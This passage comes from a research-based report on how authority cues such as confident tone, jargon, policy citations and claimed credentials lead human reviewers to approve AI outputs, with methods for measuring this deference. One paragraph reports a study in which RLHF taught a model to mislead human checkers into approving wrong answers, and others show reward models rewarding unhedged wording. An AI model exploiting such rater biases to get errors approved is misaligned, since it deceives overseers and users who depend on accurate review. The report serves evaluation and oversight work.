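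The researchers' rates are rough. The percentages imply that they checked 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so 12.5% and 24.6% represent about six and 14 wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowdworkers' drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is harder to attribute to chance because it comes from up to 300 answers per tone.

The effect can't be attributed to tone alone, because the models wrote new answers for each tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the errors in the assertive ones may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone. A cleaner test would reword a finished answer without changing its claims.

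The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have done so often. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Saving effort is therefore probably part of the explanation. Workers' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. When Hosking and colleagues included an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, crowdworkers marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

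Raters who don't check answers may reward a model that has learned only the style of a better one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on conversations with ChatGPT, then asked about 70 crowdworkers to compare the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the training didn't improve the models' performance on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes made it worse. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, one imitation model used the same overview, list and summary format as ChatGPT, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

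Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise missed the errors because the answers sounded confident and were well organised. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the style separately. Some of the high ratings may have been fair, because the imitation models had also become much better at following instructions and many of the 255 prompts may have needed little specialist knowledge.

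Both experiments used models that are now very old, and no later study seems to have repeated the assertiveness test with human participants and recent models. But recent models still make the kind of error the test examined. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

### Hedges and technical terms

People can take an answer as certain even when it contains no expression of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time if it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often if it began with a plain "The answer is". If it began with a hedge, they chose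 to look it up about 90% of the time.

The same researchers then examined human choices in datasets used to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer. Raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. But they also preferred plain answers to emphatic ones, such as "I'm 100% certain", by about the same margin, so they seem to dislike doubt without being impressed by emphasis.

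Some of this dislike is reasonable, because a hedge is evidence against an answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined can't separate the penalty for hedging from the penalty for worse answers. However, a missing hedge is weak evidence that an answer is right, because most wrong answers aren't hedged either. If two answers contain the same error, the hedged one is less likely to mislead a reader, but a rater who marks down hedges will choose the other.

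Technical vocabulary seems to influence people less than tone does. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers found factual errors about as often in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of jargon by having a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions with more technical terms but otherwise similar content. In their example, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

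In a sample of existing training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. The link between jargon and people's choices was weaker on the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice jargon more when little else differs. Alternatively, jargon in ordinary data may often accompany better answers, in which case raters were choosing those answers for their content.

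### How ratings can train a model to sound authoritative

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a model. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. As with model strengths on a Bradley-Terry leaderboard, the first answer's score minus the second's is the log-odds that people choose the first over the second.

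Suppose raters choose a direct answer over an equally good hedged one 55 times out of 100. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores the direct answer higher by $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20.

Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, whose strength is a number $\beta$. If this training worked perfectly, it would change the odds of a direct answer to

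$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_{\text{direct}} - r_{\text{hedged}})/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that used to hedge half of its answers would then hedge about 12% of them. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the reward model also scores the content, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even so, a preference too slight to worry anyone in a single vote can matter after training.

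The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The claim that raters prefer authoritative answers rests partly on data from Hosking and colleagues, which show a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how good people thought it was. But raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and a good answer is naturally more persuasive. Raters' choices against hedged answers are better evidence, though some of the hedged answers were probably worse.

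The evidence is strongest for the step from ratings to reward models. Zhou and colleagues tested one public reward model on the opening words of answers. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the hedge was on the right answer, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

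Reward models can also exaggerate what people like. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward model's choices differed from those of the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon. Jargon and four other features, including length and vagueness, had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's choices. More careful raters would not necessarily solve the problem, because a reward model could still learn to use jargon as a shortcut.

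Evidence that the finished language models change in this way is weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after RLHF, and found that the models went from using more hedges than expressions of certainty to using fewer. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

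Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave participants three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was right. After RLHF, the rate at which participants approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming tasks, although the model had not become better at either. This is good evidence that training on human approval can make errors harder to catch. The study doesn't show that authoritative wording was responsible, because a model could also learn to argue better for a wrong answer or to hide its mistakes.

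Developers can correct part of the bias in the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues took a reward model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, which are lists of numbers, and subtracted the average for one group from the average for the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that roughly corresponds to hedging. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of each new answer:

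$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions where they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers where they could not. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer was full of jargon. The models' disagreement with people about jargon then fell by 17.1 percentage points.

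### References to rules

No published experiment seems to have shown junior reviewers, compliance staff or public officials the same AI output with and without a policy reference and compared how many approved it. The refund example, in which adding "under section 4 of the policy" leads to 15 more approvals, is still a guess about how people would behave.

In the nearest test, *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced content moderators at Snapchat whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation and another 800 shown with the rule that the post had supposedly broken. To imitate an AI system's errors, the researchers included posts that broke no rule (10%) and posts that broke a different rule from the one shown (another 10%).

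Showing moderators the rule had no significant effect on their accuracy, even on harmless posts. With 80 harmless posts per moderator, there were about 2,000 judgements in each condition, so a large effect on these moderators would probably have been visible. Showing the rule didn't change their speed either. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rules only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored them. Explanations that highlighted the offending words and labelled what was wrong with them did make moderators 7.4% faster, with no significant change in accuracy.

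This is some evidence that a policy reference has little effect on people who already know the policy. We can't tell from it how a new reviewer would react, because none of the moderators was a recent hire, and Calabrese and colleagues say that explanations might affect recently trained crowdworkers more. The instructions also told moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, and a reviewer in an ordinary queue may not get that reminder. Finally, the rule was always a reason to remove a post, whereas an AI draft that cites the returns policy gives a reason to approve, which a tired reviewer may find easier to accept.

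Checking the reference can be harder than in the refund example, where section 4 is plainly about something else. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that when two AI models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and reached different decisions, they tended to cite different rules. People who judged which model had better support in the policy also often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If a real rule can be found for either decision, a reviewer learns very little about which decision is right by confirming that the cited rule exists.

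According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), New York's courts expect lawyers to understand AI tools, verify their output, and review and certify documents before filing them, but the rules don't specify how to verify the output. A junior lawyer who has to certify an AI-written argument full of references to court rules is responsible for errors she may not know how to look for.

### The voice of an institution

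A study of community health workers in rural India found that an official voice reduced deference, whereas Milgram's participants obeyed less when no institution backed the orders. The health workers, known as ASHAs, are typically women with a high-school education and limited training who work within the public health system, so they are junior in both rank and formal skill.

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 ASHAs four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that gave the same health advice. One spoke formally on behalf of the health department, one told stories about other ASHAs, one described what most ASHAs do, and one was neutral. The researchers included both right and wrong advice to see whether the ASHAs could tell the two apart.

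The ASHAs liked the storytelling chatbot best and often trusted it even when it was wrong. They liked the one that used the health department's voice least, but it made them more inclined to pause, compare the advice with what they knew and resist it if something seemed inconsistent. The differences were larger in situations where official guidance often conflicts with actual conditions.

This last result offers a possible explanation. ASHAs regularly turn official rules into advice that families will accept, so they may have learned that the department's instructions don't always work. A reviewer in her second week at a shop has no such experience with the returns policy. The official chatbot also sounded more bureaucratic, and the workers might have been less critical of a friendly message with the department's name on it. The study had 61 participants in one Indian state, so it can't settle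 how people respond to institutional voices in general, but it is evidence against the assumption that low-ranking workers will defer to anything that sounds official.

It also shows a danger in relying on preference votes. A chatbot trained on these workers' preferences would have learned to tell stories about colleagues, the style that led them to accept bad advice most often.

### Claimed credentials and the law

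There is little direct evidence on how people respond when an AI claims a profession in its own text. In the experiments by Gaube and colleagues, the credential belonged to a supposedly real radiologist, not to the AI. Wadhwa and colleagues describe an experiment by Kollerup and others in which statements about an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed how much people said they trusted it, even though the medical information stayed the same. However, stated trust is an imperfect guide to behaviour, as the radiologists' ratings in Gaube and colleagues' first experiment showed.

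People may also infer a profession from style alone. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India compared two chatbots and described one as talking like a doctor. One participant mentioned its use of "a big medicine name". But only 54% preferred that chatbot, which was not a significant majority, and the two differed in advice as well as style.

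California law reserves certain health care titles, initials and phrases for people who hold the relevant licence. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) calls this title protection. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved on 11 October 2025, extends those rules to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the protected terms in its advertising or functionality.

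The law also more broadly prohibits an AI system from using a "term, letter, or phrase" that indicates or implies that a licensed human professional is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments. Each prohibited use is a separate violation. The board that licenses the profession enforces the ban and can ask a court for an injunction.

The law covers only health care professions, so an AI that claims to be an accountant falls outside it. "As a cardiologist, I recommend" seems a clear violation if no cardiologist is involved. "Clinical guidelines recommend" probably isn't one, because it doesn't imply that a licensed person is speaking. A confident tone contains no term or phrase to prohibit, so licensing boards and courts will have to decide when a doctor-like manner implies a license. In the clear cases, a reviewer who checks drafts for a health chatbot now has a legal reason to reject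 a false credential, even when the medical advice is right.

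## How to measure deference to authority cues

No published experiment seems to have compared approval of the same AI output with and without a policy reference, so an organisation that wants to know the effect on its own reviewers will have to measure it. The most direct method is a cue-swap test, which randomly assigns reviewers to see the same content with or without a cue. Most of the work is in making sure that only the cue differs and in collecting enough judgements.

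### The cue-swap test

The shop in the refund example would start with drafts it already knows to be right or wrong. Two people who know the returns policy well decide whether each draft gives the customer the right answer, and the shop discards any draft they disagree on. It needs plenty of wrong drafts, because a reviewer who approves a right one may have judged it correctly rather than deferred.

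Someone then writes a second version of each draft that adds the cue and changes nothing else. A computer randomly picks which version each reviewer sees. No reviewer sees both versions of the same draft, since that would give away the purpose of the test. The shop can compare how often juniors and seniors approve right and wrong drafts, with and without the cue.

*Label Over Logic?* comes close to this design, although it tested labels on news comments, not AI outputs. It had 505 people rate the logic of 32 comments each on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. The fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 3.35 with a label that attributed them to a human. Sound comments averaged about 3.8 and hardly varied with the label, so an experiment with only sound comments would have shown almost no effect.

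People who saw the labels "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the others. The shop should record reviewing times too, because a cue that makes reviewers faster and less accurate has probably led them to check less.

For pairwise votes, the shop can put a different label on each answer, then swap the labels for other reviewers. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with model judges. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled "human expert" and the second "unknown source", and 44% of the time after the swap. The 18-point gap includes the label's effect twice, once in favor of the first answer and once against it, so the expert label added about nine points for an otherwise evenly matched answer. Keeping the answers in the same order prevents a preference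 for the first position from distorting the result.

The judges' written reasons never mentioned the labels. People may be more candid or more aware of what influenced them, but the shop shouldn't rely on asking them.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

A section number is easy to add or delete, but tone runs through a whole text, so testing its effect usually means rewriting the text. Language models can do this quickly, but they tend to make other changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found this when they measured how reward models respond to features such as sentiment. For example, a model told to change only the sentiment of a text would also correct its typos.

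They solved this by rewriting twice. To test an assertive tone, the shop would have a model make an assertive draft cautious, then make the cautious version assertive again. Each reviewer would see one of the two rewrites and never the original, so neither group would see the original's typos. This works if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions. It would fail if the model added claims when making a draft more assertive and dropped them when making one more cautious.

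People therefore still need to check the meaning. Two readers with no other role in the test could each note what every version promises the customer and on what conditions. If their notes differ between versions, the shop should fix the pair or drop it.

A cue can also change what reviewers believe about the case itself. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a survey that describes a country as "a democracy". The label also changes people's beliefs about where the country is, so a difference in their answers may have little to do with democracy. Similarly, "approved by the legal team" might make a reviewer think that the customer has threatened to sue. She might then approve the refund to avoid trouble, without any special respect for lawyers. Random assignment would still show that the phrase raised approval, but not that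 authority was the reason.

Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about beliefs that the label shouldn't affect. The shop could ask reviewers how likely the customer is to take legal action. If the label changes their answers, reviewers in the two groups are imagining different customers. According to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), most experiments of a related kind don't collect such beliefs, perhaps because researchers worry that the extra question would influence the main answer. The shop could avoid that by asking a separate random group of reviewers.

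Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating background details in every version helped, but only with those details and closely related ones. Describing a situation in which the feature of interest had come about by chance helped with the widest range of details.

The shop could do something similar by telling some reviewers, truthfully, that it adds section numbers to a random half of the drafts. If the numbers still raise approval among people who understand this, reasonable inference can't explain the increase. But the announcement draws attention to the cue, so the effect may be smaller than in ordinary work.

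### True and false references

A correct policy reference is useful evidence, and reviewers should respond to it. If the shop tested only correct references, it couldn't tell whether a reviewer had looked up the section or was just impressed by the number. Testing only false ones might lead it to conclude that references are harmful and remove something that helps reviewers check.

The solution is to test both. Suppose section 2 of the policy covers late returns and section 4 covers delivery times. The table shows how each reference should change approval compared with a draft with no reference.

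| Draft | Reference | Reviewer who looks it up | Reviewer who defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Section 2 | Approves more | Approves more |
| Right | Section 4 | Approves no more, or less | Approves more |
| Wrong | Section 2 | Approves less | Approves more |
| Wrong | Section 4 | Approves no more, or less | Approves more |

The wrong draft that cites section 2 is especially informative because that section contains the 30-day limit the draft breaks. The citation should lower approval among reviewers who look it up, since they can then see the error, and raise approval among those who defer.

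A false reference is itself an error, so the shop should tell reviewers to judge whether the customer gets the right outcome and to report bad references separately. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects a correct refund because of the false reference to section 4 will be marked wrong, although she has read the draft more carefully than most.

Studies of source labels also need to include both true and false labels. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 people financial advice in the style of an AI, a certified planner or an online forum, with the same facts and recommendation in each style. Some participants saw true source labels, some saw false ones and some saw none. Even without labels, people preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten measures, and true labels added little. But people rated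 the overall quality of AI-style advice 0.42 standard deviations higher with a false label than with no label.

If Kapadia and colleagues had used only true labels, they would have found almost no effect of labelling. They also had to avoid always pairing a style with the same false label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a design that does this. AI-style advice carries the forum's label in one task and the expert's in the next, and other participants see the reverse.

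Kapadia and colleagues varied tone, structure and the form of the reasoning together, so they can't say which of these made the planner's style attractive. They also didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so their results show what people like but can't show whether a label makes people accept errors.

### Discrimination and the threshold for approval

Suppose the shop runs its test with a false reference to section 4 and gets these results for junior reviewers.

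| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts approved | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 30% | 42% |

Approval has risen for both correct and incorrect drafts. Signal detection theory helps to show whether the cue has made juniors worse at telling correct drafts from incorrect ones, or just readier to approve. It assumes that each draft gives a reviewer some impression of how correct it is. Correct drafts look better on average, but some incorrect drafts look better than some correct ones. The reviewer approves any draft that looks better than some threshold.

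If $H$ is the share of right drafts that reviewers approve and $F$ the share of wrong ones, the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) give

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The first measure, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong drafts. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has a $d'$ of 0. The second, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means that the reviewer leans towards approval. Without the cue,

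$$d' = 0.842 - (-0.524) = 1.37, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.842 - 0.524) = -0.16.$$

With the cue,

$$d' = 1.175 - (-0.202) = 1.38, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.175 - 0.202) = -0.49.$$

The juniors can tell right drafts from wrong ones as well as before, but they now approve drafts on weaker evidence. Training them to spot errors might raise $d'$ without changing this shift.

Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure here because it depends on how many drafts are wrong. If half are wrong, the cue lowers accuracy from 75% to 73%. If only one in ten is wrong, the cue raises accuracy from 79% to 85%, because most drafts are right and juniors reject fewer of those. In both cases, juniors accept 42 of every 100 wrong drafts with the cue and 30 without it.

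The threshold doesn't show why juniors approve more. A cue that made every draft look slightly better would produce the same four percentages as a cue that made reviewers afraid to object. To tell these effects apart, the shop could also ask reviewers in confidence how likely each draft is to be right.

Other cues may change discrimination instead. In *Label Over Logic?*, the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments shrank from about 1.4 points with no label to about 0.5 with the human label. Ratings of sound comments barely rose, so this looks more like a loss of discrimination than a general increase in generosity.

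A cue can make reviewers stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five model judges check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same but varied how much checking the assistant claimed to have done. In the most detailed version, the assistant claimed to have rechecked the specific requirement that a wrong recommendation failed to meet.

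The judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors however detailed the claims were. But as the claims became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible judge wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Counting only missed errors would have hidden this effect. People may react differently. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was also always on the screen, which made the errors easier to catch than many real ones.

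These measures also depend on which cases the researchers count. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) counted only cases in which a person's initial answer differed from the AI's, as RAIR and RSR also do. Across ten datasets, people accepted right advice in 34% of these cases and wrong advice in 20%. Those rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so people strongly tended to keep their own answers. The shop's juniors hadn't committed to an answer before they saw the draft, so their negative $c$ doesn't mean they are more gullible than the people in those datasets.

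### How many judgements the test needs

To detect a rise from 30% to 42% in approval of wrong drafts, the shop needs about 247 independent judgements with the cue and 247 without it. The usual formula for each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4536}{0.12^2} \approx 247.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

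Finding out whether juniors are more susceptible than seniors takes far more. Suppose that the cue raises seniors' approval of wrong drafts from 20% to 24%. The cue effect is then 12 points for juniors and 4 for seniors, a difference of 8 points. There are now four approval rates, each with its own random error:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2100 + 0.2436 + 0.1600 + 0.1824)}{0.08^2} \approx 975.$$

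That is 975 judgements for each combination of group and version, or 3,900 in total, compared with 494 for the juniors alone. These counts cover only wrong drafts, so the total doubles if reviewers judge as many right drafts.

With only 247 judgements per combination, the shop would have about a 29% chance of detecting the 8-point difference between the groups. It could easily find a significant effect among juniors and none among seniors, and wrongly take this as proof that juniors are more susceptible. To support that conclusion, it has to test the difference between the groups directly.

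The shop should also decide in advance whether to compare percentage points or odds. The cue multiplies the juniors' odds of approving a wrong draft by about 1.69 and the seniors' by about 1.26, so juniors are more affected on either scale. But if the seniors' approval rate had risen by only three points, from 5% to 8%, their odds would have risen by a factor of 1.65, almost as much as the juniors'. Percentage points are better for predicting how many more errors will get through, while odds are often fairer for comparing susceptibility when the groups start from very different rates.

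### Several judgements from each reviewer

The formulas assume that every judgement is independent, but a lenient reviewer is lenient on every draft. If each person makes $m$ judgements and sees only one kind of version, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect, roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between reviewers. With ten judgements each and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The shop then needs about 469 judgements per arm for the junior effect, from 94 reviewers in all. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations of similar tables, and calculated that they needed at least 2,750 annotators.

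It is usually better to give each reviewer some drafts with the cue and some without it. A reviewer's leniency then affects both groups of drafts and largely cancels out. With the same $\rho$ and ten wrong drafts per person, five with the cue and five without, about 45 juniors would be enough if the cue affected them all equally. If the effect varied between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, the shop would need about 50. But reviewers may notice that only some drafts cite the policy and wonder why.

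This design also helps when comparing juniors with seniors, but extra drafts can't fully make up for having too few people. Suppose again that the effect varies between individuals by 10 points. A company that has only 12 seniors and wants to generalise to others like them could not reach 80% power to detect an 8-point difference, however many drafts each senior judged.

The test also needs a variety of drafts, because thousands of judgements about the same ten would provide little evidence about an eleventh. *Label Over Logic?* accounted for repeated judgements by fitting a model that allowed for differences between participants and between comments. The shop's model should also let the cue's effect vary from draft to draft, because a section number may be persuasive in a draft about a complicated refund and irrelevant in one about a simple refund.

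### Separating rank from skill

Even a clear 8-point difference wouldn't show that low rank makes people defer, because juniors usually also know less. A company can't randomly promote people to separate the two effects, but it can randomly vary how much rank matters to a particular judgement.

Researchers could tell reviewers before some batches that the head of the returns department will see their ratings with their names attached, and before others that only the research team will see them. Both statements must be true. If juniors approve drafts partly because they fear contradicting a superior, the authority cue should have a larger effect when the department head will see their ratings. If they approve wrong drafts because they don't understand the policy, the cue should have about the same effect in both kinds of batch.

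The shop needs drafts without the cue in both kinds of batch, because being watched can change judgements by itself. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people change their threshold to avoid mistakes when someone observes them. In Almog's experiment, expecting a review made annotators follow an AI less often. The relevant measure of deference is how much more the cue affects approval when a senior person will see the rating. No published experiment seems to have tested this with AI outputs.

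This comparison needs a large sample for the same reason as the comparison between juniors and seniors. But each reviewer can work under both conditions, so the company doesn't need hundreds of seniors. It should still be careful with a null result, because reviewers who don't believe the promise of privacy will be equally cautious in every batch.

Before the test, the shop can measure skill by scoring reviewers on drafts without cues. It can then compare juniors and seniors who were equally good at telling right drafts from wrong ones. If the juniors still respond more to the cue, skill at this task is a less likely explanation. The remaining gap could come from rank, job security or being new to the company, so this comparison works best together with the test that varies who sees the ratings.

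Researchers have used such baselines to study advice from AI, as Rosbach and colleagues did with their pathologists. In five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. They found no systematic differences in $d'$ or $c$ between the best and worst performers. This is some evidence against assuming that the least skilled people are quickest to accept advice, although the people in these datasets weren't responding to authority cues.

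A short baseline is a rough measure of skill. Someone with a true accuracy of 75% will often score 65% or 85% on 20 drafts, because the standard error is about 10 points. If juniors are less skilled on average, their high scores are more likely to be due to luck than seniors' high scores, so matching the two groups by score won't fully remove the difference in skill. With 60 drafts, the standard error falls to under 6 points. The baseline should use different drafts from the main test, since reviewers may remember their earlier answers.

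### Audits of existing votes

A company that already has thousands of preference votes can look for signs of deference without running an experiment. The usual tool is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an average effect for each feature while allowing for differences between groups of votes. A simple version for authority cues would be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = (\gamma + g_v)\,x + \delta\,q + u_{AB},$$

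where $x$ is how many more cues answer A has than answer B, $q$ is the difference in other features such as length, and $u_{AB}$ allows for the usual advantage of one AI model over the other. The average weight of a cue is $\gamma$, and $g_v$ is the amount by which voter $v$ departs from it. Adding a term for the voter's rank would show whether cues are more strongly associated with juniors' votes.

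Hou and colleagues used a more elaborate model of this kind for citations in scientific answers. They began with many terms for differences between groups of votes, then removed those that improved the model too little to justify the added complexity. As a check, they ranked the AI models by the strengths their regression estimated. This ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the platform's own.

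They stress that their results are correlations, since no list of controls is sure to capture every difference in quality. Reber and colleagues illustrate the danger with data in which negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalized only typos would appear to penalize negative sentiment. Comparing juniors with seniors is also difficult because they may vote on different questions. Most votes don't include a record of which answer was right, so an audit can't show whether a cue helped a wrong answer win.

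Audits are still useful for choosing which cues to test. Hou and colleagues also point out that a model judge can learn to rely on a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences. If answers with credentials win more often because they are better, a reward model may learn to reward credentials, including false ones.

In the experiment with scrambled citation titles, Hou and colleagues also tested wrong publication years, and every model judge marked down the altered answers. Surprisingly, random past years lowered scores more than future years, even though future years are obviously impossible. The audit alone couldn't have shown this, because few real answers cite papers from the future.

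### Seeded errors

Most tests last a few days, and reviewers may be more careful than usual during them. To measure deference in everyday work, the shop can place outputs it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, in the queue. Adding the cue to a random half of them creates a continuous cue-swap test. The shop has to remove the seeded errors before they reach customers or training data.

Seeding also greatly reduces the number of drafts reviewers have to judge. Measuring the junior effect requires 494 judgements of wrong drafts. If 2% of ordinary drafts are wrong, reviewers would have to judge about 24,700 drafts to reach that number. At 10%, they would have to judge about 4,940. But raising the share of errors may change how carefully reviewers look for them.

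Research on visual search gives a sense of how large this change can be. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the displays, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. A test in which half of the drafts are wrong may therefore make reviewers look much more vigilant than they normally are.

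How rare errors are can also change the measured cue effect. In the invented example, the cue raised juniors' approval of wrong drafts from 30% to 42%. If errors were so rare that juniors approved 85% of wrong drafts without a cue, the same shift in threshold would raise approval to only about 91%. The measured effect would be half as large, although the cue influenced juniors just as strongly.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that rarity mainly affects people's threshold for reporting a target, and has less effect on their ability to recognise one. When people learn whether each answer was right, they become more reluctant to report a rare target. Without feedback, this reluctance is often weaker or absent. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time, they even count more things as targets when real ones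 become rare.

Reviewing drafts is probably more like classification than searching a picture, and annotators seldom get feedback. When errors are rare, they might start rejecting correct drafts over trivial faults. The shop should therefore measure how often reviewers reject correct drafts at a realistic error rate, instead of assuming that rare errors always make people too lenient.

Frequent seeds can also improve the performance they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another block, they added 50 displays that each contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%, and the students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays.

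When students looked for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the same letter. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets helped mainly by making that kind of target seem more common. If the shop's seeds all contain wrong refund periods, reviewers may get better at spotting those but not invented discounts. The catch rate on seeds would then overstate how many errors reviewers catch in general.

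It is less clear how much seeding affects professionals. Airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into scans of passengers' bags and alert the operator immediately afterwards, mainly for training and monitoring. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers. The shop can test for an effect by varying the share of seeds from week to week. If the catch rate rises with the share, the lower catch rate is the better estimate for ordinary work. Seeds would be more representative if they were copied from errors that reviewers missed in the past and included several types.

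### Why agreement can mislead

Companies often judge annotators by how often they agree with each other, because this can be measured without knowing the right answers. But a cue that influences everyone in the same direction can raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

Suppose half of the shop's drafts are wrong and two juniors judge each one independently. Without the cue, they agree 63% of the time and each is right 75% of the time. The cue raises agreement to 65% and lowers accuracy to 73%. A stronger cue that led juniors to approve 95% of right drafts and 80% of wrong ones would raise agreement to 79% and lower accuracy to 57.5%.

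Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the strong cue appears on every draft, kappa falls from 0.25 to 0.05, because two people who approve almost everything will usually agree anyway. That drop is a warning sign. But if the cue appears on a random half of the drafts, kappa rises to 0.30 even though accuracy has fallen to 66%, because both juniors tend to approve the drafts that carry the cue and this shared habit counts as real agreement.

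The shop could send a random sample of drafts to reviewers who see them without the cues, then compare their judgements and the juniors' with the verdicts of people who have checked each draft against the policy. Adding a third junior wouldn't expose the problem if she saw the same cues.

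## How to reduce deference to authority cues

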